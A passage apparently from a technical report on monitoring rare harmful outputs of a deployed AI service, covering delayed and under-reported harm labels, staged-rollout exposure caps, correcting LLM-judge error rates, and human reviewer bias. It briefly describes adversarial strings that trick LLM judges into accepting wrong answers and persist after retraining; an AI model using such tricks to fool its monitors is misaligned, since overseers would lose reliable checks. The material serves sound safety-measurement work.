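Suppose one version of the model produces 100 harmful outputs per million and the other 300. The average Δ over the two versions is 100 per million, so with 14 million labels outstanding, the delay term for stable losses is 1,400 harmful outputs. An operator who split the traffic evenly for the 14 days before any label arrived would cause the same number of extra harmful outputs. The term does not depend on how long the service runs.

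With adversarial losses, the total delay D over 100 days is 100 million × 14 million, so √D is about 37 million. The safer version produces only 10,000 harmful outputs in that time, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The √D term is so large because the environment can hold the losses fixed for d + 1 rounds and then change them. No label from such a block arrives in time to help with the rest of it, so the learner in effect makes T/(d + 1) blind guesses, each counting for d + 1 rounds. Regret grows with the square root of the number of guesses, and multiplying by the d + 1 rounds per guess gives (d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T). Attackers who changed their methods every two weeks would create roughly this situation.

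The algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues starts as if the distributions were fixed. Once the labels show that an action is worse, it takes that action less often but never stops, in case the losses fall later. If the losses prove unstable, it switches to a method for adversarial losses. A safety operator may well object to the continuing trials, since they send users to the version that looks more harmful.

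Delay also changes which simple method is best. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) compares two standard methods. The first always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. If labels arrive d rounds late, it may repeat a poor action for d rounds before any label corrects the estimate, which can add regret of order Kd with K actions. The second rotates through the actions not yet ruled out, so the delay adds regret of only order d. In simulations with 20 actions, rotation became the better method at a delay of around 200 rounds.

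Lancewicki and colleagues allow any distribution of delays, including labels that never arrive. If the delay does not depend on the loss, regret is at most of order R/q + d(q) for every share q of the labels, where R is the regret bound without delay and d(q) is the time, counted in decisions, by which that share has arrived. If half the labels arrive within 14 days and the rest never do, setting q = 1/2 gives a bound of order 2R plus the number of decisions made in 14 days.

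### When the delay depends on the harm

Harm reports violate that condition, because only harmful outputs produce them. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a milder version of the problem, with three actions. Good results from the best action and bad results from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. The rotation method eliminated the best action early, and its regret then grew linearly.

To address this, they compute two estimates for each action, one that counts every missing label as the best possible result and one that counts it as the worst. The learner drops an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case, allowing for random error. This achieves little when user reports are the only labels. If users report five outputs per million as harmful and the rest have no label, the harm rate could be anywhere between 5 per million and 100%.

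Delays that depend on the loss hurt learning more when the learner generalizes from one action to another. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study learners that predict loss as a linear function of n features. The delay term grows with √n when the delay depends on the loss, so 100 features make it about ten times larger, but otherwise the number of features doesn't affect it.

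### Silence that may mean "harmless" or "not yet"

Online advertisers face a problem much like that of harm reports. They learn of a purchase when it happens, but if a customer has not bought yet, they cannot tell whether the customer will buy later or never. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite data from the advertising company Criteo, in which 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks later.

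Only purchases, or in the safety case harms, produce labels here, so averaging the labels that have arrived always gives 100%. Treating outputs with no label yet as harmless underestimates the harm rate, most of all for the newest outputs. Vernade and colleagues therefore correct for the age of each case.

Let r be the chance that an output ever leads to a report, and τ(a) the share of those reports that arrive by age a. An output of age a has produced a report by now with probability r × τ(a). If output i has age aᵢ, the expected number of reports so far is r × Σ τ(aᵢ). Dividing by the sum gives the estimate

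r̂ = (reports so far) / Σ τ(aᵢ).

Each output is weighted in the denominator by the probability that a report about it would have arrived by now, estimated from how quickly past reports came in. If a new version has produced a million outputs a week for three weeks, the first week's outputs count more than the third week's because their reports have had longer to arrive.

| Age | Outputs | Share of reports expected by this age | Outputs × share | Reports so far |
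|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 1,000,000 | 60% | 600,000 | 3 |
| 3 weeks | 1,000,000 | 80% | 800,000 | 4 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | | 1,600,000 | 8 |

Counting unreported outputs as harmless gives an estimate of 8/3,000,000, or about 2.7 reports per million outputs. The corrected estimate is 8/1,600,000, or 5 per million. With eight reports, its standard error is about 1.8 per million.

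Vernade and colleagues assume that the learner knows the delay distribution from past data and that it is the same for every action. A new version whose harms take longer to surface would break the second assumption. If only half the expected share of its reports had arrived at each age, the estimate would be half the true value, and the version would look safer than it is.

They also recommend confidence bounds designed for rare events, because algorithms that use them learn much faster when rates are below 1%. General-purpose bounds are very loose at such rates. For the two versions compared earlier, (log T)/Δ over 100 days is about 92,000, but serving only the worse version would cause 20,000 extra harms.

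In *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018) deal with an unknown delay distribution by ignoring any report that arrives more than m rounds after the action. The learner then estimates r × τ(m) instead of the true rate r, where τ(m) is the probability that a report arrives within m rounds. It can still find the best version if τ(m) is the same for all of them, because multiplying every rate by the same number doesn't change their order. With K versions and T rounds, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT/τ(m)), so this lower bound is twice as high when the window includes a quarter of the reports as when it includes all of them.

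### Separating the harm rate from the reporting rate

Even a perfect correction for delay gives only r, the rate of reported harm, which is the harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that users ever report. An r of 5 per million could mean 100 harms per million with 5% reported, or 500 per million with 1% reported. If outputs are independent, the number and timing of reports have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more reports improves the estimate of r but cannot separate the harm rate from the reporting rate. A version that draws half as many reports may therefore be half as harmful, or it may do harm that users notice half as often.

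Statisticians face this problem when disease and injury counts are under-reported. The methods in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) can separate the event rate from the reporting rate only if experts supply enough outside information. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) corrects tuberculosis counts from Brazil, but notes that a different prior would probably have changed the results and suggests that only a validation study could be less subjective.

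A random audit can serve as a validation study for harm reports by estimating the share of harmful outputs that users report. If reviewers audit 1,000 random outputs a day for 100 days and find 10 harmful ones among the 100,000, the estimated harm rate is 100 per million. The service's 100 million outputs over the same period would then include about 10,000 harmful ones. If users eventually report 500 of them, the estimated reporting rate is 5%.

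A 95% confidence interval around ten finds runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, so the reporting rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 10.4%. Once audits have established the reporting rate, user reports can reveal a change in harm sooner than further audits would, because there are far more of them. But reports can also jump because users' behaviour has changed, so the operator has to keep auditing.

### Complaints that cannot be traced

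Sometimes the operator cannot tell which output a complaint concerns, for example when the only record is a daily total. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the feedback arriving in each round. The algorithm works in phases, repeating one action for many rounds in a row so that most of the feedback arriving then belongs to that action. Between phases, it discards some feedback so that results from one phase are not counted in the next. If the distributions are fixed, the delays are not too long and the learner knows the average delay, the worst-case regret has the same order as with traceable feedback.

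Anonymous feedback increases regret more when losses are adversarial. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting, where the loss from one action may also be spread over d + 1 rounds. The best achievable regret is of order √((d + 1)KT), compared with √((d + K)T) when the learner can trace each loss to its action. With ten versions (K = 10) and a long delay, the anonymous rate is about three times as high.

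The method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues repeats each action for at least 2d + 1 rounds and uses only the feedback from the last d + 1, when earlier actions no longer affect the total. With a 14-day delay, each version would have to run alone for at least 29 days. *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2020) removes the need to know how long the effects last, but the regret for adversarial losses then rises to order T^(2/3).

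Using only one version for a month exposes users for a long time to one that may be dangerous. An operator can often avoid this by assigning each user to one version, because the operator may know who complained even without knowing which output the complaint is about.

Tracing reports requires keeping track of outputs whose labels have not yet arrived. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) shows that tracking very few outputs at a time is enough to achieve the best regret rate for adversarial losses, provided the learner either knows each delay in advance or can stop tracking an output early. With ten actions and a long fixed delay, the learner needs to track about four outputs, up to a constant factor. More labels would not improve the rate because the delay already adds so much regret in the worst case.

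### Signals that arrive early

A released output may produce quick evidence, such as an angry reply, long before any harm report. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, model this as an immediate signal with S possible values, followed by a delayed loss that depends only on the signal. If the relation between signal and loss is stable, regret is of order √((K + min(S, d))T), up to logarithmic factors. If that relation can change arbitrarily, the rate is √((K + d)T), the same as with no signal. Neither rate depends on whether the relation between action and signal is stable.

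Their algorithm collects the delayed losses for each value of the signal. Once it has enough, it uses a slightly lowered average loss for that value in place of the label. With two model versions, ten bands of risk score as the signal and a delay of 1,000 rounds, the factor under the root falls from 1,002 to 12. Over a long enough run, this cuts the regret rate to about a ninth.

The run may have to be very long, because the algorithm needs about as many losses for each value as there are labels outstanding. In the running example, that is 14 million labels per band. Under the guarantee of Esposito and colleagues, the algorithm may wait for the real label on up to 2 × 10 × 14 million outputs, or 280 days of traffic.

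*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) studies the favourable case in which each action's signals change over time but their relation to the loss does not. That could describe a service whose mix of requests shifts from week to week. A new attack that produces harmful outputs with low risk scores would change the relation, and the score would mislead the controller until the delayed labels arrived. A new model version could have the same effect if its outputs were more harmful than the old version's at the same score.

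### Harm before the first label

All these bounds allow a large loss at the start. The lower bound of Lancewicki and colleagues includes a term proportional to the average Δ times the delay, because no algorithm can distinguish a good action from a bad one before the first label arrives. A better algorithm cannot remove this term, but an operator can reduce the harm by sending less traffic to a new version.

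In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) call the losses that build up before the evidence arrives a "hidden debt". Their algorithm mixes a trusted baseline policy with a learner. It gives the learner more weight only when the labels received so far show that the baseline is worse by a clear margin, and the required margin grows with the delays. Regret against the baseline stays nearly constant, and the worst-case regret is of order √T + √D.

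The baseline must take every action with some minimum probability. An earlier theorem shows that an algorithm with constant regret against a single fixed action must have linear regret against others. A baseline that sent 1% of traffic to an untested version would expose users to 10,000 of its outputs a day, and none of the resulting harm would count as regret against the baseline.

In a staged rollout, an operator gives a new version a small share of traffic and increases it in steps. This allows a direct cap on exposure. Let B be the number of harmful outputs that the operator is prepared to accept, H the number already known, and p the highest harm rate that seems credible. Let U be the number of released outputs without a final label, whether the delay comes from users or from the operator's own review queue. Expected harm stays within the budget if H + pU ≤ B, so the cap is

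U ≤ (B − H)/p.

With a budget of ten and a p of 1 in 1,000, the cap is 10,000 outputs. This cap only controls the average number of harms, and the actual number would exceed ten about 42% of the time. For a 95% chance of staying within the budget, the expected number must be about 6.2 or lower, which allows roughly 6,100 outputs. Over a 14-day delay, that is about 435 outputs a day, less than 0.05% of the service's traffic.

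The operator can raise the cap only when evidence arrives, and a lack of reports is weak evidence when users report only 5% of harms. Even at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that users report none of the harms in 6,100 outputs. A single report corresponds to about 20 harms, which is twice the budget.

Reviewers who can check 1,000 outputs a day could instead check every output of the new version. If they found no harm in the first 6,100, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate would fall to about 1 in 2,000, and the cap could double.

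*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) automates a similar rule for software releases. At each stage, the algorithm chooses the largest group of users for which the risk of exceeding the budget stays within a set tolerance. To keep the total risk at 5% over five stages, each stage can have a tolerance of about 1%. The algorithm plans each stage from the results of earlier ones, so a long reporting delay would slow the whole rollout. Its basic version assumes that outcomes are normally distributed. Li and colleagues argue that this is safe for other distributions when the numbers are large, but a handful of rare harms is too few for that argument to hold. An operator would then need their extension to other outcome models or a cap based on counts.

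Any such cap is reliable only if the true harm rate is no higher than the assumed worst case. If the true rate were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 6,100 outputs would include about 61 harmful ones, and the service would have released all of them before the first report arrived.

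## Theory and experiments on mistaken labels

Wrong labels distort both the measured harm rate and any monitor trained on them. An operator who knows the labeller's error rates can correct the measured rate with simple algebra. But when harm is rare, measuring those error rates precisely enough may take more human labels than counting the harm directly.

### The measured harm rate

Let θ be the base rate, r the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate. The labeller flags a fraction r of the harmful outputs, which make up a share θ of the total, and a fraction f of the harmless ones, which make up the remaining 1 − θ. The measured rate is therefore

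m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

For the judge in the running example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, this gives the 1,090 flags a day from the first section, of which only 90 are correct. If recall fell to 50%, the total would drop only to 1,050. Halving the false positive rate would remove 500 flags.

The relative error of the measured rate, (m − θ)/θ, equals f/θ − (1 − r + f). Misses can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but the false-positive term f/θ grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The two kinds of error cancel when θ = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for the judge in the example. The measured rate is too high below that base rate and too low above it.

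False positives also hide changes in the amount of harm. If harm tripled from 100 to 300 outputs a day, the judge would raise only 180 more flags, an increase of about 16%. A rise in its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.118% would add as many, so a small change in the judge, perhaps after a model update, could look like a tripling of harm.

### Correcting the count

The equation for m can be rewritten as m = f + (r − f)θ. Solving for θ gives

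θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges. In the running example, the operator subtracts the 1,000 expected false flags from 1,090 and divides the remaining 90 by 0.899, which gives about 100 harmful outputs.

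The correction adjusts the total, not the individual verdicts, so the operator still does not know which 90 of the 1,090 flags are right. A judge can also produce a good total while making many mistakes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these partly cancelled, so the measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

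If the measured rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports this for three of four corrected rates on a film dataset, where one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, replaced negative values with zero. This makes each estimate a possible rate, but it biases the average upwards because it raises some estimates and lowers none.

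The formula cannot correct the measured rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns in conversations with deployed transaction agents. The paper warns that, without independent human labels, a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, because the judge may be unable to detect the problem.

### How many labels the correction needs

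To estimate r and f, the operator has people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also labelled. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(m̂) + θ² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ)² Var(f̂)] / (r − f)².

When the base rate θ is 1 in 10,000, θ² is 1 in 100 million, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters. The factor (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so it barely reduces the uncertainty about the false positive rate. With n checked harmless outputs, Var(f̂) is f(1 − f)/n.

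The table shows the standard error this causes in the estimated number of harmful outputs a day, when the true number is 100. It leaves out random variation in the number of flags, which averages out over longer periods. The last column gives the standard error if the operator ignores the judge and counts the harmful outputs among the same human labels.

| Random outputs checked by people | Error when correcting the judge | Error when counting directly |
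|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 320 |
| 100,000 | about 110 | about 32 |
| 500,000 | about 50 | about 14 |
| 3,100,000 | about 20 | about 6 |

At 1,000 reviews a day, reaching the last row would take more than eight years. For the same accuracy, correcting the judge takes about twelve times as many human labels as direct counting. The judge's false flags are ten times as common as the harm, and their random variation in the checked sample obscures the quantity the operator wants to measure.

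Reviewing flagged outputs is much more efficient. If reviewers check a random 500 of the 1,090 flagged outputs, they find about 41 harmful ones, and weighting that count gives an estimate of 90 flagged harms with a standard error of about 10. This is the two-group audit from the first section, with the judge's verdict in place of the risk score. The operator no longer needs a separate estimate of f, but still has to audit unflagged outputs to learn how many harms the judge misses.

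Any sample used to estimate error rates must also resemble the traffic. Suppose 1% of outputs answer medical questions, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones but only 0.05% of harmless outputs on other topics. Its overall false positive rate is about 0.1%. An operator whose test set contained no medical questions would assume a rate of 0.05% and, after correcting for it, estimate about 650 harmful outputs a day instead of 100. For this reason, Pinterest draws its validation samples from the same weighted design as its daily measurements.

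Prediction-powered inference combines human and judge labels without estimating r and f. It starts from the harm rate among the human-labelled outputs. It then takes the judge's flag rate on all outputs, subtracts its flag rate on the human-labelled ones, and adds a multiple of the difference. If people label a random sample, that difference averages zero, so even a bad judge does not bias the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the Rogan–Gladen estimator becomes unstable as the judge gets worse, while PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, degrades more gradually.

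Random human audits can protect against mistakes that several LLM judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds confidence intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. In one test, the researchers raised the correlation between judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. In another, they made all the judges fail on the same items, about 8% of the total. The intervals stayed valid in both tests, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

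Validity does not make the judge's labels informative, though. A variance formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) implies that, unless the operator knows something more about the judge, adding judge labels can reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between judge and human labels. In the running example, that fraction is about 7%, so even a million judge labels would save the operator only about 7% of the audits.

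### Testing a limit instead of estimating a rate

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test on the judge's labels. Because the measured rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, θ is below α exactly when m is below

α′ = f + (r − f)α.

The operator has only estimates of r and f, so the test lowers this threshold by a safety margin. The model passes if the judge's flag rate is below

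c = α′ − z√[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n₀].

Here N is the number of judge-labelled outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the flag rate, the recall and the false positive rate. Setting z to 1.645 gives roughly a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is at the limit.

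Suppose the limit is 25%, and a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate labels 10,000 outputs. People label 100 more, of which 25 are failures. The unadjusted threshold α′ is 30%, and the margin lowers it to 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model could pass with a true failure rate of up to 24.1%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these error rates the "oracle gap". With only the 100 human labels and no judge, the cut-off would be 17.9%.

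They tested the method on classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech and on unsafe answers from a language model. It kept wrongful passes near 5%, and with good judges it passed acceptable models more often than a test on human labels alone. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still, but no practical method matched a test given the judge's true error rates.

Feng and colleagues also prove when a judge is worth using. With many labels, the judge-based test beats the human-only test if and only if

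(r − f)² > [α² r(1 − r)/θ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

In the running example, with a limit of 2 in 10,000, the left side is about 0.8 and the right side is about 10. With the same recall, the judge's false positive rate would have to be below about 0.0045%, or 45 false flags a day instead of 1,000.

With 100,000 human labels and a million judge labels, the judge-based test would pass this service only about 21% of the time, although its harm rate is half the limit. A test that used only the human labels, and passed the service if reviewers found 12 or fewer harmful outputs, would pass it about 79% of the time. If the harm rate were at the limit, reviewers would find 20 harmful outputs on average, and the service would pass this test about 4% of the time.

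The 5% guarantee is approximate. Its error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels in each class, and a random sample of 100,000 labeled outputs would include only about ten harmful ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest using exact binomial limits instead.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit of rare harm often finds no harmful outputs at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is

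p ≤ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided that n is above 30. In the running example, a day of 1,000 clean audits is consistent with as many as 3,000 harmful outputs a day, thirty times the true number. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the operator would need 30,000 audits without finding a harmful output. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a run that clean will occur only 5% of the time.

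The rule also limits what an operator can learn about a judge's misses. Suppose reviewers check 500 unflagged outputs a day for 100 days and find no harm. The upper bound on the rate of harm among unflagged outputs is then 3 in 50,000, or about 60 missed harms a day. Since the judge catches 90 a day, the operator can conclude only that its recall is probably above 60%.

Researchers testing a model before release can avoid some of this by making failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies the failures, then works back to their natural rate. With 1,024 labels, its estimates tracked true rates down to a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in most of the cases tested. The method requires control over how the model generates its outputs, so it cannot replace audits of outputs that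 users have already received.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When human labels are scarce, the estimates of r and f can be far from the truth. Shen and colleagues restrict them to plausible ranges and estimate all three unknowns together. Each human-labelled output falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
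| Harmful | θr | θ(1 − r) |
| Harmless | (1 − θ)f | (1 − θ)(1 − f) |

An output with only a judge label is flagged with probability m. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, chooses the values of θ, r and f that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping r and f inside 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. If the judge caught 22 of 25 harmful outputs, for example, r must lie between about 0.77 and 0.93. More human labels narrow the intervals.

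This reduced the mean squared error on toxic comments and unsafe model answers by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the model answers when human labels were few.

The restrictions introduce bias if they exclude the true values. In Shen and colleagues' theoretical analysis, which fixes r and f at assumed values, more data does not remove this bias. A small error in the assumed false positive rate matters (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the assumed recall, or about 10,000 times as much in the running example.

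Their simulations also show that the method can do much worse than human labels alone when failures are rare. With 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and an excellent judge (99% recall and a 1% false positive rate), the typical error was about 1.3 percentage points when half of all outputs were failures, compared with about 5 points for human labels alone. When 1% of outputs were failures, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 1 point for human labels alone and 1 point for always answering "zero".

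A likely cause is that, when the failure rate is 1%, about 37% of random samples of 100 outputs contain no failures and so provide no information about recall. The average estimate was only 1.8%, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the error. Shen and colleagues warn that the data may barely determine the answer when the human sample contains few failures.

### Errors that slow learning and errors that mislead it

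Labels are also used to train monitors, where the cause of a labeling mistake matters as much as its frequency. Suppose each label is flipped at random with probability τ, regardless of the output. An output of a kind that is harmful with probability η then gets a harmful label with probability τ + (1 − 2τ)η. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that these flips multiply the difference between η and one half by 1 − 2τ, which shrinks the difference but preserves its sign as long as τ is below one half.

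A learner can therefore still find out which kinds of output are more likely harmful than not, but it needs more labels. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2τ)², where τ is the fraction of labels flipped. The learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

In class-conditional noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the true label but not on the content. Each kind of output then gets a harmful label with probability f + (r − f)η, which is the equation for the measured rate applied to that kind alone. When r is above f, this probability rises with η, so ranking outputs by it puts them in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which classifies signals in astronomy, concludes that the only difficulty is setting the decision threshold.

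User reports fit this model if users report 5% of every kind of harm and never report harmless outputs. An operator who should block outputs with more than a 1 in 6 chance of harm could then train a monitor to predict reports and block outputs with more than a 1 in 120 chance of being reported. The monitor would learn to rank outputs correctly by their chance of harm, even though 95% of harmful outputs are labelled "harmless".

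Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on class-conditional labels by changing the loss function. Let ℓ₁ be the loss of a prediction if the output is harmful and ℓ₀ its loss if the output is harmless. The corrected losses are

- for the label "harmful", [(1 − f)ℓ₁ − (1 − r)ℓ₀] / (r − f)
- for the label "harmless", [rℓ₀ − fℓ₁] / (r − f).

A harmful output gets the first label with probability r and the second with probability 1 − r. Averaging the two corrected losses with those weights gives exactly ℓ₁, and the same calculation for a harmless output gives ℓ₀. On one synthetic dataset, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues were more than 88% accurate when 40% of the labels were corrupted.

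The correction requires both error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice. It also amplifies random variation when r − f is small. With user reports, the corrected loss for a reported output is 20ℓ₁ − 19ℓ₀, so a few reports can dominate training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic checkers that reward language models during training, finds the same weakness in that setting. A related correction requires only the rate at which a checker rejects right answers. With real checkers, it typically raised the models' scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

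**Mistakes that depend on the content** are harder to correct. If users never report one kind of harm because they asked for it, those outputs get the same labels as harmless ones, and more reports will not separate the two. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) noted that existing loss corrections did not cover such cases. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that if labels carry too little signal for a share ε of the inputs, then in the worst case a two-class learner has an extra error of at least ε/2, however many noisy labels it gets. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar result and gives it as a reason to collect some clean labels.

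The controller's own actions can also cause labelling mistakes. Suppose two kinds of output are each harmful 1 time in 1,000, and the operator reviews all of the first kind and releases all of the second. Reviewers label 1 in 1,000 of the first kind harmful, but users report only 1 in 20,000 of the second. A monitor trained on these labels would wrongly rate the first kind twenty times as dangerous, and the operator would keep reviewing only that kind. Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict may also lean towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists this as a weakness of its own human labels, because the labelling form displayed the judge's answer.

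An adversary looks for the judge's mistakes and repeats them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained judges to resist short strings that had tricked them into accepting wrong answers. Average wrongful acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. An error rate measured before an attack is a poor guide to the rate during one. The review also reports that a loss correction failed when the wrong labels followed the trained model's own errors, even though the researchers had supplied the true error rates.

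### Human reviewers of rare events

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people miss a larger share of positive cases when those cases are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom see a positive case say "no" more often, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for prize money. Participants decided whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous. Participants received no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding.

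The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback images, which was either 20% or 50%, and the form of the answer, which was either yes or no or a probability. Each participant worked under only one of the four combinations. The researchers then recalibrated the probabilities with the formula

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability, p′ the new one, and α and β are constants fitted to the feedback images. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for example, a probability of 36% becomes about 75%. They fitted the constants first for each person and then again for the averaged answers of the group.

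Raising the share of blasts in the feedback to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the images that participants were labelling without feedback had not changed. In the groups with 20%, the form of the answer and the recalibration made a large difference:

| Labels, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Share of blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person, original answers | 35% to 40% |
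| One person, recalibrated probabilities | about 58% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Nine people, average of individually recalibrated probabilities | about 55% |
| The same average, recalibrated for the group | about 9% |

Recalibrating each person separately led to more missed blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections are unstable because each person sees only a modest number of feedback images. The averages were then much too low. Roughly three quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% were blasts. Group recalibration raised many of these averages above 50%, while false alarms stayed at about 3%. Even without recalibration, averaged probabilities missed fewer blasts than yes-or-no votes did.

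Image classifiers trained on the labels largely inherited their errors. The classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, while the labels themselves missed 28%. The classifiers trained on the group-recalibrated labels missed the fewest.

A majority vote does not reliably remove such errors. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If each person misses 30% of positives, the majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts when blasts made up only 10% of what they saw, and majorities of seven missed even more.

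Real reviewers are not independent either. If they all overlook the same cases, voting will not correct the error, even when each reviewer is usually right. In the field experiment, the miss rate for individually recalibrated answers stayed near 55% as the number of people per image increased. Voting does help with mistakes that differ between reviewers. In two policy areas at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers had recall about 3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer and a false positive rate 1 to 2 points lower.

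The experiment used a single image task in which one case in five was positive. In the running example, reviewers of random outputs would see one harmful output in 10,000, so the effect could be stronger there, but its size is unknown. An operator can add known harmful outputs to the review queue to give reviewers more positive cases and to measure how many they miss. The measured recall will be too high if the planted cases are easier to recognize than real ones. Epping and colleagues also advise keeping a separate test set with the same share of positives as the real traffic.

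False alarms take less work to correct than misses. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs, 1,000 random audits a day produce about one false find a day and one true find every ten days. A second reviewer can check every find in minutes, but catching the misses would require someone to read all 1,000 outputs again. Misses also raise the limit given by the rule of three, because n audits by reviewers with recall r give only as much evidence as rn perfect audits. If reviewers miss 40% of harmful outputs, the upper limit on the harm rate after n audits with no finds rises from 3/n to 5/n.

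## Theory and replay experiments on adjustable thresholds

After estimating how much harm gets through, an operator still has to choose a release threshold, the risk score at which the system stops releasing outputs. The operator can set it once using labelled past outputs, but that setting can become wrong when the traffic changes. Online risk control instead keeps adjusting the threshold in response to observed losses, so that the average loss approaches a chosen target. The basic method guarantees this for any sequence of outputs, even one that an attacker has designed. But it requires observed losses, and harm labels arrive late or not at all.

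### The update rule

Suppose the system releases output t if its risk score is below λₜ and blocks it otherwise. The loss Lₜ is 1 if the system released a harmful output and 0 in every other case. With a target α and a step size η, the next threshold is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − η(Lₜ − α).

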